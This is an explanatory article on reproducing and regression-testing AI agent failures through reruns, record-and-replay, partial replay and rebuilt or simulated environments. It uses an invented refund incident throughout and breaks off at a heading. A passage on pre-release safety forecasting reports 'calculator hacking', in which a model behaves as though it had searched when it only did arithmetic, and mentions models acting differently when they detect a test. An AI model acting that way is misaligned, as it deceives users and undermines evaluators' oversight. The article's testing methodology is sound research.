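If a failure recurs in 68% of reruns, a single rerun will be free of it 32% of the time even if nothing has been fixed. The number of clean runs needed to decide that a failure is fixed therefore depends on how often it recurs.

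A rerun that is free of the original failure can still fail in another way. When Luan and colleagues used full reruns to repair failures, only 6.90% of the failures led to an accepted answer within three attempts, so most of the reruns that avoided the original failure must have gone wrong in some other way. The shop's test would catch such runs because it accepts only the correct refund.

Successful runs were even harder to repeat. The researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. The agents had probably been lucky on many of these tasks the first time.

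The same kind of luck can make an agent appear to improve on a collection of old incidents. Suppose the shop saves 100 failures, each from a request that the agent gets wrong 30% of the time. If the developers change nothing and rerun each request once, about 70 will pass. The developers saved only requests that the agent had failed, so the score started at zero and could only rise.

### Whether the repairs were real

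Luan and colleagues also compared several ways of getting a failed run to reach the right answer. Their own method, SymTrace, uses simple rules to find symptoms such as the agent repeating a request without making progress or claiming an answer that no tool result supports. When a model confirms a symptom, SymTrace replays the run up to that step, adds a note describing the evidence, and lets the agent continue.

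| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with the old answer and a request to reflect on it | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with the old answer and general criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step, with a general instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, with a general instruction | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with a note on the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

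The targeted method repaired 108 failures with one attempt at each, while plain reruns repaired 37 with up to three. Replay to a random step did much worse than the targeted method, so replay alone doesn't explain the gain. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of describing the symptom.

The comparison is less favourable to the targeted method than "one attempt against three" suggests, because that method used 1,328 recorded model calls in total and the plain reruns used 1,021. The counts also look inconsistent. On CrewAI, plain reruns repaired 7 of 184 failures, so the other 177 should have had three attempts each, 531 in total. The study records only 254 model calls for that condition, less than half the number of attempts. Either the count is incomplete, or many attempts failed before reaching the model, which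 would make plain reruns look worse than they are.

The reruns also used a slightly different prompt from an ordinary first attempt. It mentioned an earlier failed or uncertain attempt and asked for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed. This might lead an agent to answer without looking anything up. One rerun passed the benchmark's checks with a guess. Asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, the agent answered 30% and said it was relying on general patterns. The same checks determined which targeted repairs counted, so some of those may be guesses too.

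Some of the failures were probably impossible to repair. In one task, the agent had to add up refunds for cancelled orders, but the researchers' set-up gave it a placeholder instead of the shopping site's address, so no rerun could have reached the orders. Another of the study's four example failures contains a similar placeholder. The study does not report how many of the 536 failures had this problem. Many such failures would raise the recurrence rate and lower the repair rate of every method.

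The tasks also differ from most work in a live product. The agents failed on 89% of them, while a company would normally release an agent only if it succeeded most of the time. A mostly reliable agent's failures probably recur less than 68% of the time, as the shop's do, at 30%. All the tasks came from web benchmarks with known answers, and all the runs used one model, whose exact version the researchers could not confirm. "Repaired" also meant only that one failed run reached an accepted answer after a person or program intervened. The shop needs a new version of its agent that handles the next customer correctly without that help.

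### Reproducing bugs from written reports

SymTrace had a full record of every failure. Developers often have only a user's description, and they can reproduce a much smaller share of failures from that. In *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?*, Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 201 reports from 16 open-source agent systems. These reports were relatively good, because each described a single problem clearly and the project's developers had already written a change that resolved it. After about 500 person-hours, the researchers had 50 reproducible cases, which they published as AgentIssue-Bench. That is about 25% of the reports, with about 10 person-hours spent for each success.

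AgentIssue-Bench gives four main reasons why the other reported failures could not be reproduced. The model's output varied, an outside tool or library had changed, the report left out necessary details, or the old version of the agent would not run properly. The first reason partly reflects the benchmark's own rules, which required running each test three times on the faulty version and three times on the corrected one, and dropping it if the results were inconsistent. The shop's refund failure, which occurs in 30% of runs, would have appeared in all three runs on the faulty version only 2.7% of the time. AgentIssue-Bench therefore contains few failures of that sort, and its 25% reproduction rate should not be taken as the share of agent bugs that are real.

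A later paper, *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026), gives 43 bugs and 150 hours for the same benchmark. The conference version of the original paper, *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, still gives 50 cases and 500 hours. Three of the later paper's authors worked on the original, but they do not explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues use a program that reads bug reports, rebuilds the old version of the agent, and writes a test that must fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. They have collected 200 reproducible bugs so far. The tests may replace the model and the network with stand-ins, which removes most of the variation described above. This suits their purpose because they collect only bugs in the scaffold.

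## Recording a run and replaying it

A developer who has the trace of an incident can replay it by restarting the agent's code and, whenever it calls the model or a tool, giving it the stored result instead of making the call. A rerun of the kettle complaint produces the wrong refund about 30% of the time, but a replay can produce it every time because the model's bad decision comes from the trace.

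Other papers use "replay" differently. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, lists five replay modes. Three of them, including one called "exact", inspect the record without running any code. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "record and replay" to mean using successful runs to guide an agent through similar tasks.

### Replay in conventional software

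Programmers were replaying conventional programs long before they had agents. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that can record programs as large as the Firefox browser. rr relies on the fact that a processor mostly does the same thing when it starts from the same state and gets the same input. It records everything that crosses the boundary from the operating system into the program, and later runs the program again with the recorded inputs. If the program read a file, the replay supplies what it read without opening the file again. rr also runs only one part of the program at a time and records when it switches between parts, because parts that run at once could finish in a different order during the replay.

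This captures nearly everything, but the records are large and highly parallel programs slow down a lot. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposed recording only the messages between parts of a program and the order in which the parts run. Recorders for agents work at an even coarser level, storing whole model replies and tool results.

Workflow engines, which run business processes that have to survive a crash, use replay to recover. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* gives the example of a pizza order. The computer processing the order crashes partway through, and another one runs the code again from the start. When the code requests a step that the event history lists as complete, Temporal supplies the recorded result, so a customer who has already been billed does not get a second bill. Steps after the end of the history run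 for real.

Recovery works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order. In another of Temporal's examples, a random number decides whether the code waits four hours before making a report. In the first run the number is 84, so the code waits. In the replay it is 14, so the code goes straight to the report. The history has a wait at that point, so the replay can't continue. Temporal treats model calls as outside steps and stores their results, so the rest of the code can stay predictable.

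### How a replay works

A boundary is a point where the agent's code receives something it does not determine, such as a model reply or a tool result. Developers who use *Chronicle* mark boundaries by adding one line of code above each function that calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a tool that sits between the agent and the network and records the traffic. This takes less work than marking boundaries by hand, but *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points out that a network recorder misses tools and memory inside the agent's own program. With manual marking, if the developer forgets a boundary, that call runs live during the replay without warning.

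During the live run, the recorder saves each request and its result in order. The record of the kettle incident might have five entries (all invented):

| Entry | What the agent's code sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | The customer's complaint | "Look up order 4821" |
| Lookup 1 | Order 4821 | Kettle, $39.00, arrived 3 days ago |
| Model 2 | The complaint and the order record | "Refund 4821 on order 4821" |
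| Refund 1 | Order 4821, amount 4821 | Paid $4,821.00 |
| Model 3 | Everything so far | "Your refund is on its way" |

Each entry should also include the model and code versions and the settings that the provider actually received. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes logs that listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted the temperature and the models had run at the provider's default. Each failed attempt needs its own entry, because otherwise a later success hides it. Recording all this takes little time or storage. *Chronicle* added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per entry.

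The record of a real complaint contains the customer's name, her address and perhaps her payment details, and a regression test may stay in the company's code for years. *Chronicle* removes secrets before it stores anything, but keeps the structure of the data so that tests still work. Temporal's *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* tells developers to scrub personal data from production histories or not to use them for tests outside production. The scrubbing has to treat a value the same way everywhere it appears. If the recorder blanked out the order number in the lookup result but left it in the refund request, the record would no longer show where the 4821 came from.

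To replay the run, the developer starts the agent's code again with the same opening message and configuration. SymTrace, a system by Luan and colleagues, needs the code between the boundaries to do the same thing whenever it gets the same results, and it needs a record of every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent. Code that reads the clock breaks the replay unless the developer also records the time.

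At each boundary, the replay program looks for the matching entry. *Chronicle* matches by position, so the second model call gets the second stored reply, regardless of what the request contains. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole model request, including the prompt, model name and tool definitions, and looks for a reply stored under the same hash. SymTrace checks both the position and the content of the request.

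If the shop's developers rewrote the prompt to explain which field holds the price, counting would still return the refund of 4821 that the model chose under the old prompt. A hash would find no match, which is safer, but the same would happen after somebody corrected a spelling mistake, so hash-based recordings go out of date quickly. According to the documentation of Bernstein, a small open-source tool, all older recordings stopped matching when the hash began to include settings such as the temperature.

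Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* suggests recording one interaction with an expensive model and then trying many agent configurations against it for free. Replaying the stored reply can test the code around the model, but not how the model would respond to a new prompt.

When the program finds a match, it returns the stored result without running the real tool, so replaying the kettle incident issues no refund. When it finds none, it should stop and report the request. *Chronicle* stops if the code crosses a boundary more or fewer times than in the record, for example because of an extra retry. It misses a change in sequence if the code still crosses each boundary the right number of times. In the shop, it would not detect that new code paid the refund before looking up the order. The paper suggests a lightweight check on the overall sequence, but the release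 it evaluates doesn't include one.

A mismatch may mean that the new code is broken or just that it works differently. If it just works differently, the developer has to make a new recording or have something else answer the requests missing from the old one.

### Full and partial replay

In a full replay, every result comes from the recording, and only the code between the boundaries runs. This is useful when the fault is in that code. If the scaffold had truncated the order record and lost the price, a full replay could confirm that the repaired scaffold includes the price in the second request to the model. It couldn't show whether the model then refunds the right amount.

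A full replay also cannot test a repair to a tool. Suppose the developers change the refund tool to reject any amount above the order's price. The tool is behind a boundary, so the replay returns the stored "Paid $4,821.00" without running the tool's code. A test that requires a refund of $39 or less fails before the repair and keeps failing after any repair to the tool. If the developers rewrote the test to accept the stored result, it would keep passing even after somebody deleted the new rule.

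A partial replay, which *Chronicle* calls cut-point replay, takes some results from the record and runs the other steps live. For the refund test, the developer takes the first two model replies and the order lookup from the record, so the agent decides to refund 4821 every time. The refund tool then runs live in the test copy of the shop. The old version pays $4,821 and the test fails, while the new version rejects the amount and the test passes. The test copy is essential because a tool that runs live during a replay has real effects, and Chawla and Koul warn that replay mode does not protect against these effects.

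The steps after the repair usually have to run live as well. The stored final reply tells the customer that her refund is on its way, which is no longer true after the rejection. A live model would receive the rejection and might try again with 39, or apologise and pass the customer to a colleague. Because these replies can vary, testing how the conversation ends takes repeated runs, while testing whether the tool rejects 4821 takes only one.

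A pass shows that the tool now blocks this mistake, but the model may still make it as often as before. If the developers repair the prompt instead, they have to run the second model call live and estimate a failure rate again. Even when the earlier steps come from the record, a live model may choose a different action, so Shah's tool reports how often the model repeats the recorded action rather than presenting the replay as exact.

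### Six invented incidents

*Chronicle* tests partial replay on six invented incidents. One is a refund whose amount comes from the order number, like the kettle refund. In another, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock and the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The rest are a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to the wrong account and the deletion of a live file. Each agent makes a model call, a tool call and another model call, but a fixed script replaces the model.

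For each incident, the test had to fail the faulty version of the tool and pass two others, one with a guard against the unsafe action and one with a harmless edit. Partial replay gave the correct result for all 18 versions. A baseline that took every result from the record marked all 18 as failing, including the 12 good ones.

The evaluation also included 192 "mutants" of the guarded tools. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as "greater than" in place of "at least", and a test kills it by giving it a different verdict from the original. On the recorded input, 110 mutants did the same thing as the original, so no test with that input could have killed them. Partial replay killed 51 of the other 82 (62%), and the baseline killed none. The 31 that survived partial replay changed only details that the test ignores on purpose, such as a status label, and still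 blocked the unsafe action.

The baseline was bound to score zero because it never runs the tool. A more interesting comparison would be an ordinary software test that calls the refund tool directly with order 4821 and amount 4821, which should do just as well on incidents this simple. The write-up of Chawla and Koul's talk illustrates the stock example with a few lines of Python that pass the bad order straight to the tool, without using their recorder. A recording should help more when a long run has built up a situation that would be tedious to recreate by hand, but these incidents have three steps each and no loops or retries.

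Each recording also covers only one input. In the invented refund incident, the guard is a flat cap on the amount. Only an opposite case, such as the shop's broken laptop, where a large refund is correct, would show that this fix is too crude.

The experiments also don't show how well a recording captures a run with a live provider. Full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times, but the scripted model introduced little variation. *Chronicle* also can't record parallel tool calls, and it can't yet replay an error from a boundary whose results come from the record. In the case of the customer whom the shop paid twice, if the slow payment service caused a timeout error, the replay would omit the error that made the scaffold send the payment again.

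Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays of five workloads, without network access. This self-reported result mainly shows that a program can store network replies and return them reliably.

### What counts as the same run

Before saying that a replay matched the original, a developer has to decide what to compare. Khatchadourian sets out several levels, which would reveal different things about the shop's agent:

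| Compared between two runs | A difference it could reveal in the shop |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent grants a refund in one run and refuses it in the other |
| Which tools the agent used | In one run it never looked up the order |
| Order of the tool calls, with repeats | In one run it called the refund tool twice |
| Tools and arguments | It sent 4821 in one run and 39 in the other |
| Tools, arguments and results | The payment service accepted a request once and rejected it once |

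In the kettle incident, the agent made the same decision and called the same tools in the same order as in a correct refund. Only the amount it sent was different, so comparing the two runs without the arguments would show no difference.

Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, compared 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. Khatchadourian calls them replays, but they were reruns, with the models answering afresh each time. In the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. Some of these differences could matter to a bank. Given a trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time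 but still changed its decision.

These percentages depend on the number of runs. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. The study used three runs for hosted models and eight for local ones, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

The program also couldn't compare arguments or results, because the logs did not record them consistently. When an agent's decision changed between runs, the program rewrote the log with an empty list of tool outputs, even though those outputs might have explained the change.

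### Hidden differences between replays

Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* that the number of successful replays can depend heavily on how they are compared with the original runs. They used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates apps such as a phone, a music service and a payment service, which agents use by writing short pieces of Python. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 made with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and ran the recorded code again in fresh copies of AppWorld, so the model's decisions came from the record while the apps ran live. A replay counted as exact only if the printed output, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict all matched the original in two separate attempts.

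With the archive's declared settings, including a fixed seed, 42 of the 71 runs replayed exactly. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator to that seed before every step, 68 did. Of the other three, two printed slightly different error messages and one ran out of time.

Most of the gap involved logins. When an agent logs in, AppWorld gives it a token, a string that proves its identity in later requests. The token's expiry time depends on the random number generator. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, only 1 replayed exactly with the declared settings, while 27 did after the resets. All 41 runs with fewer logins replayed exactly both ways.

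In 25 of the 29 rejected replays, the first mismatch was the text of a token's expiry. When Liu and Lu let those replays continue, 24 reached the same databases and verdict as the original, and the other ran out of time. The remaining four rejected replays printed the right output and got the right verdict, but left different data in the phone app. The two methods therefore differed by 26 runs when everything had to match, by 4 when only the databases and verdict had to match, and by none when only the verdict had to match.

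Ignoring the token text would let more replays pass. This seems harmless when all the agent's later actions come from the record, but it is riskier in a partial replay, where a live model reads the text and might react to it.

Two replays can match on the output, databases and verdict and still differ in ways that affect the next step. Both methods exactly replayed one run with 20 logins. Every login had produced the same token with the resets and a new one without them, but the output didn't show this because the run printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first. This worked without the resets, but with them the app refused the change because the first token was identical to the latest, which the logout had cancelled. Comparing the databases could not have revealed this difference because AppWorld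 keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside them.

They also requested a password reset at the end of the same run. The two replays printed the same response but stored different data, because the random number generator was at different points in its sequence. Setting the generator to the same point beforehand removed the difference. The difference may be harmless, since different reset codes can both be valid.

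Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem with saved copies of an agent's state. For all 24 states they tested, the restored copies matched one another, but they differed from what the original run did next for 9 states in one comparison and 20 in another. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this. Restoring the random number generator's position made all 24 match the original run.

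Hidden state matters most in partial replay, where live code continues from the reconstructed situation. The shop's refund tool might keep a list in memory of the orders it has already refunded. If the replay takes the first refund from the record, the tool never runs and its list stays empty. A second, live request could then go through even if the tool would have blocked it in a real run, and the test would fail because of the replay.

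It is unclear how often such differences change a test's result. Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld and examined the effect of tokens in a single run. They found no discrepancies in 12 runs from another benchmark, BFCL, but they chose those runs to cover different tools, so the sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

They did find that running AppWorld's check could spoil the comparison. The check left part of the program pointing to a different database, so exporting the changes afterwards sometimes produced the wrong data. Exporting after the check would have reduced exact replays from 42 to 35 with the declared settings, and from 68 to 58 with the resets. Developers can avoid this by saving the final state before running the check.

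## Rebuilding the environment in which the agent failed

Suppose the shop's developers change the prompt, and the new version of the agent sensibly looks up the customer's past refunds before it pays a new one. The old version never did this, so the record of the kettle incident contains no list of past refunds. A replay can only stop or return an error at that point, and the developers don't find out whether the agent would have refunded $39.

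*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use databases, web services and other tools, and it answers their calls from a recording of a successful run. An agent may take the recorded steps in a different order or word a call slightly differently, but a call with no counterpart in the recording returns an error. This penalises some agents that find a new and valid route. Kamiński and colleagues accept that because every model then faces the same environment, and they describe their scores as lower bounds. The penalty is harder to accept in a regression test, because a repair is meant to change what the agent does, and replay works best for versions that behave like the old one.

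To test such a version, a developer has to rebuild enough of the environment that it can respond to new queries. She can do this in four main ways, or combine them.

| Option | What it preserves | Main cost | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in a sandbox | The real tools and data | Building and maintaining the copy | Outside services; anything the snapshot left out |
| Archived web pages | The look and code of real pages | Recording each site | Any step that needs a new answer from the site's server |
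| Simulated tools | The ability to answer any call | Writing the rules, or paying for a model | Facts, if the simulator invents a plausible answer |
| Live service | The service as it is today | Real side effects; constant upkeep | Comparisons between versions tested on different days |

### Snapshots and archived pages

A snapshot is a stored copy of a system's state. The developer loads it into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions have no outside effects. The shop would restore its database as it was just before the agent paid for the kettle. When the new version of the agent checks for past refunds, the real lookup code searches the restored data and correctly finds none. A snapshot from the next day would not work because it would contain the $4,821 refund.

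Such environments take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Copies of large websites also need a lot of storage. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that the WebArena benchmark's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB.

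A snapshot also freezes the interface. Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of the web, and kept the data and tasks the same across all six. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. A browser agent that passes a test on an old snapshot may therefore fail on the current site.

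If the agent failed on someone else's website, the developer can't copy the site's database, but she can archive its pages. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with Web Archive files, which store a site's text, images, scripts and network responses. A small server plays the archive back to an ordinary browser. Because the page's scripts still run, the agent can open menus or move sliders in an order that nobody recorded. Code checks the final state, such as whether a slider is set to 4, so the agent can take any route to it.

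When an archived page needs something the recorder didn't capture, the agent sees an error. For example, an agent could pick a date in an archived booking form, but it could search for flights on that date only if someone had recorded that search. Some sites are hard to archive because they block robots. Others put the time or a random session number in their web addresses, so the playback server needs special rules to find the matching file. Because of these limits, archives work best for short tasks, such as those in WARC-Bench, each of which a person could do in 20 actions or fewer.

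Srivastava and colleagues also had a model write 62 artificial websites. On the benchmark's development tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 73% of the time on artificial sites and 62% on archived real ones. Most of the other models also did better on the artificial sites. The tasks differed too, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the sites alone, but an artificial page may lack the clutter that caused the original failure.

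### How Datadog rebuilds past outages

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had the same problem with clutter. Its agent, Bits Investigation, searches measurements, logs and other signals for the cause of an outage. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the company tests it. The account and its figures come from Datadog itself.

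The team had added a feature that gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start of an investigation. It worked in a handful of test cases, but it brought in irrelevant signals and made other investigations worse. Testing each tool separately didn't catch such problems, because the agent could get correct results from several tools and combine them wrongly. Rerunning investigations on live systems didn't work well either, because the systems kept changing and the data from an old outage eventually expired.

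Datadog now builds each test from a past investigation. The test contains the root cause, such as a program that the system shut down for using too much memory, and a "world snapshot" of the signals available at the time. The agent never sees the root cause. The snapshot keeps the relationships between signals and the queries that lead to the relevant data, instead of the raw data. Barton does not explain what the agent gets back if it requests something outside the snapshot, which a repaired agent is likely to do.

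The first snapshots contained only signals closely tied to the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team therefore added components that were unrelated to the failure but belonged to the same platform or team, or had a similar name. It could not add them to many of the old tests because the data had expired. After the team discarded and regenerated tests, it had 35% fewer, and the pass rate was roughly 11% lower. Barton says that the tests now predict how the agent does in real use, but gives no figures. The pass rate may have fallen partly because the set contained different outages.

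A company should therefore save data soon after an incident, and save more data than seems necessary. For the kettle refund, the shop should keep the customer's whole account, including her other orders.

Datadog gets most of its tests from customers' feedback on investigations. The agent turns a remark like "it was slow" into a precise root cause, and people review the drafts that get low confidence scores. The company says this cut the time to validate a test by more than 95% in one week. However, an agent that helps write the expected answers for its own tests may build its misunderstandings into them. Datadog compared the agent's root causes with people's judgments, but Barton doesn't report how often they agreed.

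### Simulated tools

The shop can restore its own database, but its payment provider won't give it a copy of its systems, so the shop needs a simulated tool. This can be a short program that accepts a refund request, records the amount and returns a confirmation. The program can also reply slowly, which the shop needs to recreate the failure in which it paid a customer twice. A simulated tool is inexpensive and predictable, but it handles only the calls that its author expected.

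A language model can answer nearly any call, but it may invent facts. If the agent asks for the customer's past refunds, the model may return a correctly formatted record of a refund that never happened. The agent would then fail the test for correctly declining to pay.

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make such simulators realistic. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, so they took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. This is fairly simple for chat, but in coding work one response may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. An unreleased model acting on live systems could do the damage the researchers wanted to forecast.

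For the coding experiment, they used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools, with four kinds of help:

- It could see the original run, so it could give an identical call the recorded result and base its answer to a similar call on that result. It could also reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
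- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files that the employee hadn't yet saved to the project's history. It could run the agent's commands there and return the real output.
- It could search a database of tool calls and results from other conversations to see what a typical reply looks like.
- It could read from network services, but not change anything on them.

The original run helps less when the new model takes different actions from those recorded, which is when a developer most needs a simulator. The copy of the code doesn't have this problem, because it can run commands that nobody has tried before.

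To measure realism, the researchers showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one with simulated tools, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulation used none of the four kinds of help, and in 49.5% when it used all of them, which is about what guessing would give. Each kind of help that the researchers tested separately also seemed to improve realism.

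This is good evidence that the simulated runs looked real to GPT-5.4, but weaker evidence that the tools' answers were right. If a simulator wrongly told the shop's agent that the kettle cost $59, the conversation would still look normal. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated results it judged, so it may have failed to detect its own habits. On the other hand, the test was harder than necessary in one way, because GPT-5.4 had produced the real runs and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. The judge could have picked up on differences between the two models as well as faults in the tools.

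Realism matters partly because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also asked a model to classify runs as real use or tests. In their ChatGPT data, it classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Separating errors in the environment from errors in the prefix

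A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the rebuilt environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model bring different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two in their ChatGPT experiments, where GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. After the release, they also had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own conversations. This gave them three rates for each kind of misbehaviour: the forecast from the old prefixes, the rate from the new prefixes, and the rate in real use. The total error is the product of two ratios:

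real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate from new prefixes) × (rate from new prefixes ÷ forecast)

The first ratio compares the same model on similar conversations inside and outside the rebuilt environment, so it shows the environment's error. In the second, only the prefixes differ. The two ratios can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other is below.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They calculate that with a perfect environment, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator case (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8.4).

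Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and that behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference. The error did not involve the coding experiment's simulator, but it shows how much a rebuilt environment can hide a failure that depends on a tool. A developer who saw 1.7 cases where there had been 35 might conclude that a repair had worked.

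### Testing against the live service

A live service already has its own data and code, so it doesn't need rebuilding. But it is a poor place to test actions that move money or send messages, and it keeps changing. Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded tool calls on live servers, without a model. Of 938 calls, 33% returned exactly the same result as before, 67% returned something different, and 0.4% failed because of an identifiable change in the service. Developer tools gave the same result in 90% of calls, compared with 19% for science and health services. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, so the share of broken calls could be as high as 26%.

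Many of those differences may be harmless, but together they make tests outdated. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites. About two years later, 47% of them were impossible or had an outdated reference solution. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that for 13 of 100 live-site tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site's. The researchers could not reach the sites for another 16 tasks.

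How fast a test goes out of date depends on what it stores. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpack for under $75, and checked the agents' claims against the web pages they cited. The average score for the same finished work fell from 69.0% to 63.0% when it was judged again after 20 days, and to 61.4% after 30. But new runs of three agents 30 days apart, each judged promptly, showed no consistent decline in scores. The tasks were still usable after the old answers had gone out of date. A test that requires "a backpack for under $75" should therefore last longer than one that requires a particular backpack.

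Teams that maintain live tests often disagree about what to do with the broken ones. WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on live sites, contains many dates that have passed. *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536 of the tasks and moved the dates in 64 of them forward by three years. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes less careful changes, which can make an agent seem to improve. One team dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another changed a task that required a cookie recipe with five stars to accept 4.5.

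*PersonaTrail* (2026) finds tests that need attention by repeating the recorded clicks on the live site, without using a model. It keeps a task if at least three attempts reach the recorded final page. If a product is no longer on sale, the maintainers can replace it without changing the rest of the task. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer so that later readers can see whether the site has changed.

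None of this makes a score from March comparable with one from June. *RMSWeb* (2026) therefore runs all the models it compares in the same time window. The shop's developers could similarly alternate runs of the old and new versions of the agent on the same day, so that any change in the service affects both.

### What to reset between runs

Twenty runs are twenty separate pieces of evidence only if they don't affect one another. Suppose the shop's developers forget to restore the database after each run. The first run correctly refunds $39. In every later run, the agent sees that refund and declines to issue another. If the check requires a new refund, the first run's success causes the other 19 to fail. If it accepts any $39 refund on order 4821, all the later runs pass, even if the agent does nothing.

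The developers should restore databases, files and any data stored by simulated tools, end login sessions, clear caches, and set the test copy's clock back to the same point. If the agent has long-term memory, they should restore it to what it contained just before the incident. A note left from an earlier run, such as "refund the price, not the order number", would make the next run too easy, while emptying the memory completely could remove the cause of the failure.

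Srivastava and colleagues give every run its own copy of the archived site, and Datadog keeps the data of each rebuilt outage separate. Runs can still interfere with each other through a shared service. In an early experiment, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine out of ten Wikipedia runs because their program sent too many requests at once and the site limited them. They then let only one process use each server at a time. Otherwise, a developer might count one fault in the test as nine agent failures.

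A simple way to check for leftover state is to run the do-nothing control straight after a successful refund. The control should fail. If it passes, something from the previous run is still there.

### Checking the rebuilt environment with the old version

Before testing a repair, the developers should run the old version of the agent in the rebuilt environment. It should fail about as often as before and in the same way. The shop's agent made the refund mistake in 6 of 20 runs in the original test copy. If the developers then replace the payment service with a simulated one and see no failures in 20 runs, they should suspect the simulator. An agent that fails 30% of the time would complete 20 runs without a failure less than once in a thousand times. Three failures in 20 would be less worrying, because the same agent has about an 11% chance of three or fewer.

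Williams and colleagues made this comparison for their coding simulator and found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates with simulated tools and in employees' real work. A company that has seen a failure only once in real use has no rate to compare with, but it may be able to estimate one. The shop can search its records for complaints about broken goods and count how many led to a refund larger than the price. In the rebuilt environment, the old version should also succeed on ordinary requests about as often as before, because an environment can reproduce one failure and still be too easy in general, as Datadog's first snapshots were.

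Running the old version can't test every simulator response, because that version never requests the customer's past refunds. The simulator could return the wrong refund history in every run without changing the old version's failure rate. After running the repaired agent, a developer should therefore search the traces for tool results that weren't in the original record and compare a few of them with what the real service returns.

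## Testing the whole run or a single step

Once the environment works, a developer can start the agent in it either at the customer's first message or partway through the recorded run. A whole-run test starts from the task and checks the outcome, such as whether order 4821 has exactly one new refund, for $39. A step test starts from a recorded prefix, the part of the run before the step under test, and checks the agent's next action or a short continuation. For the kettle refund, the prefix would be the complaint and the order record, and the test would fail if the agent then sent the refund tool any amount other than 39.

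### How many runs each test needs

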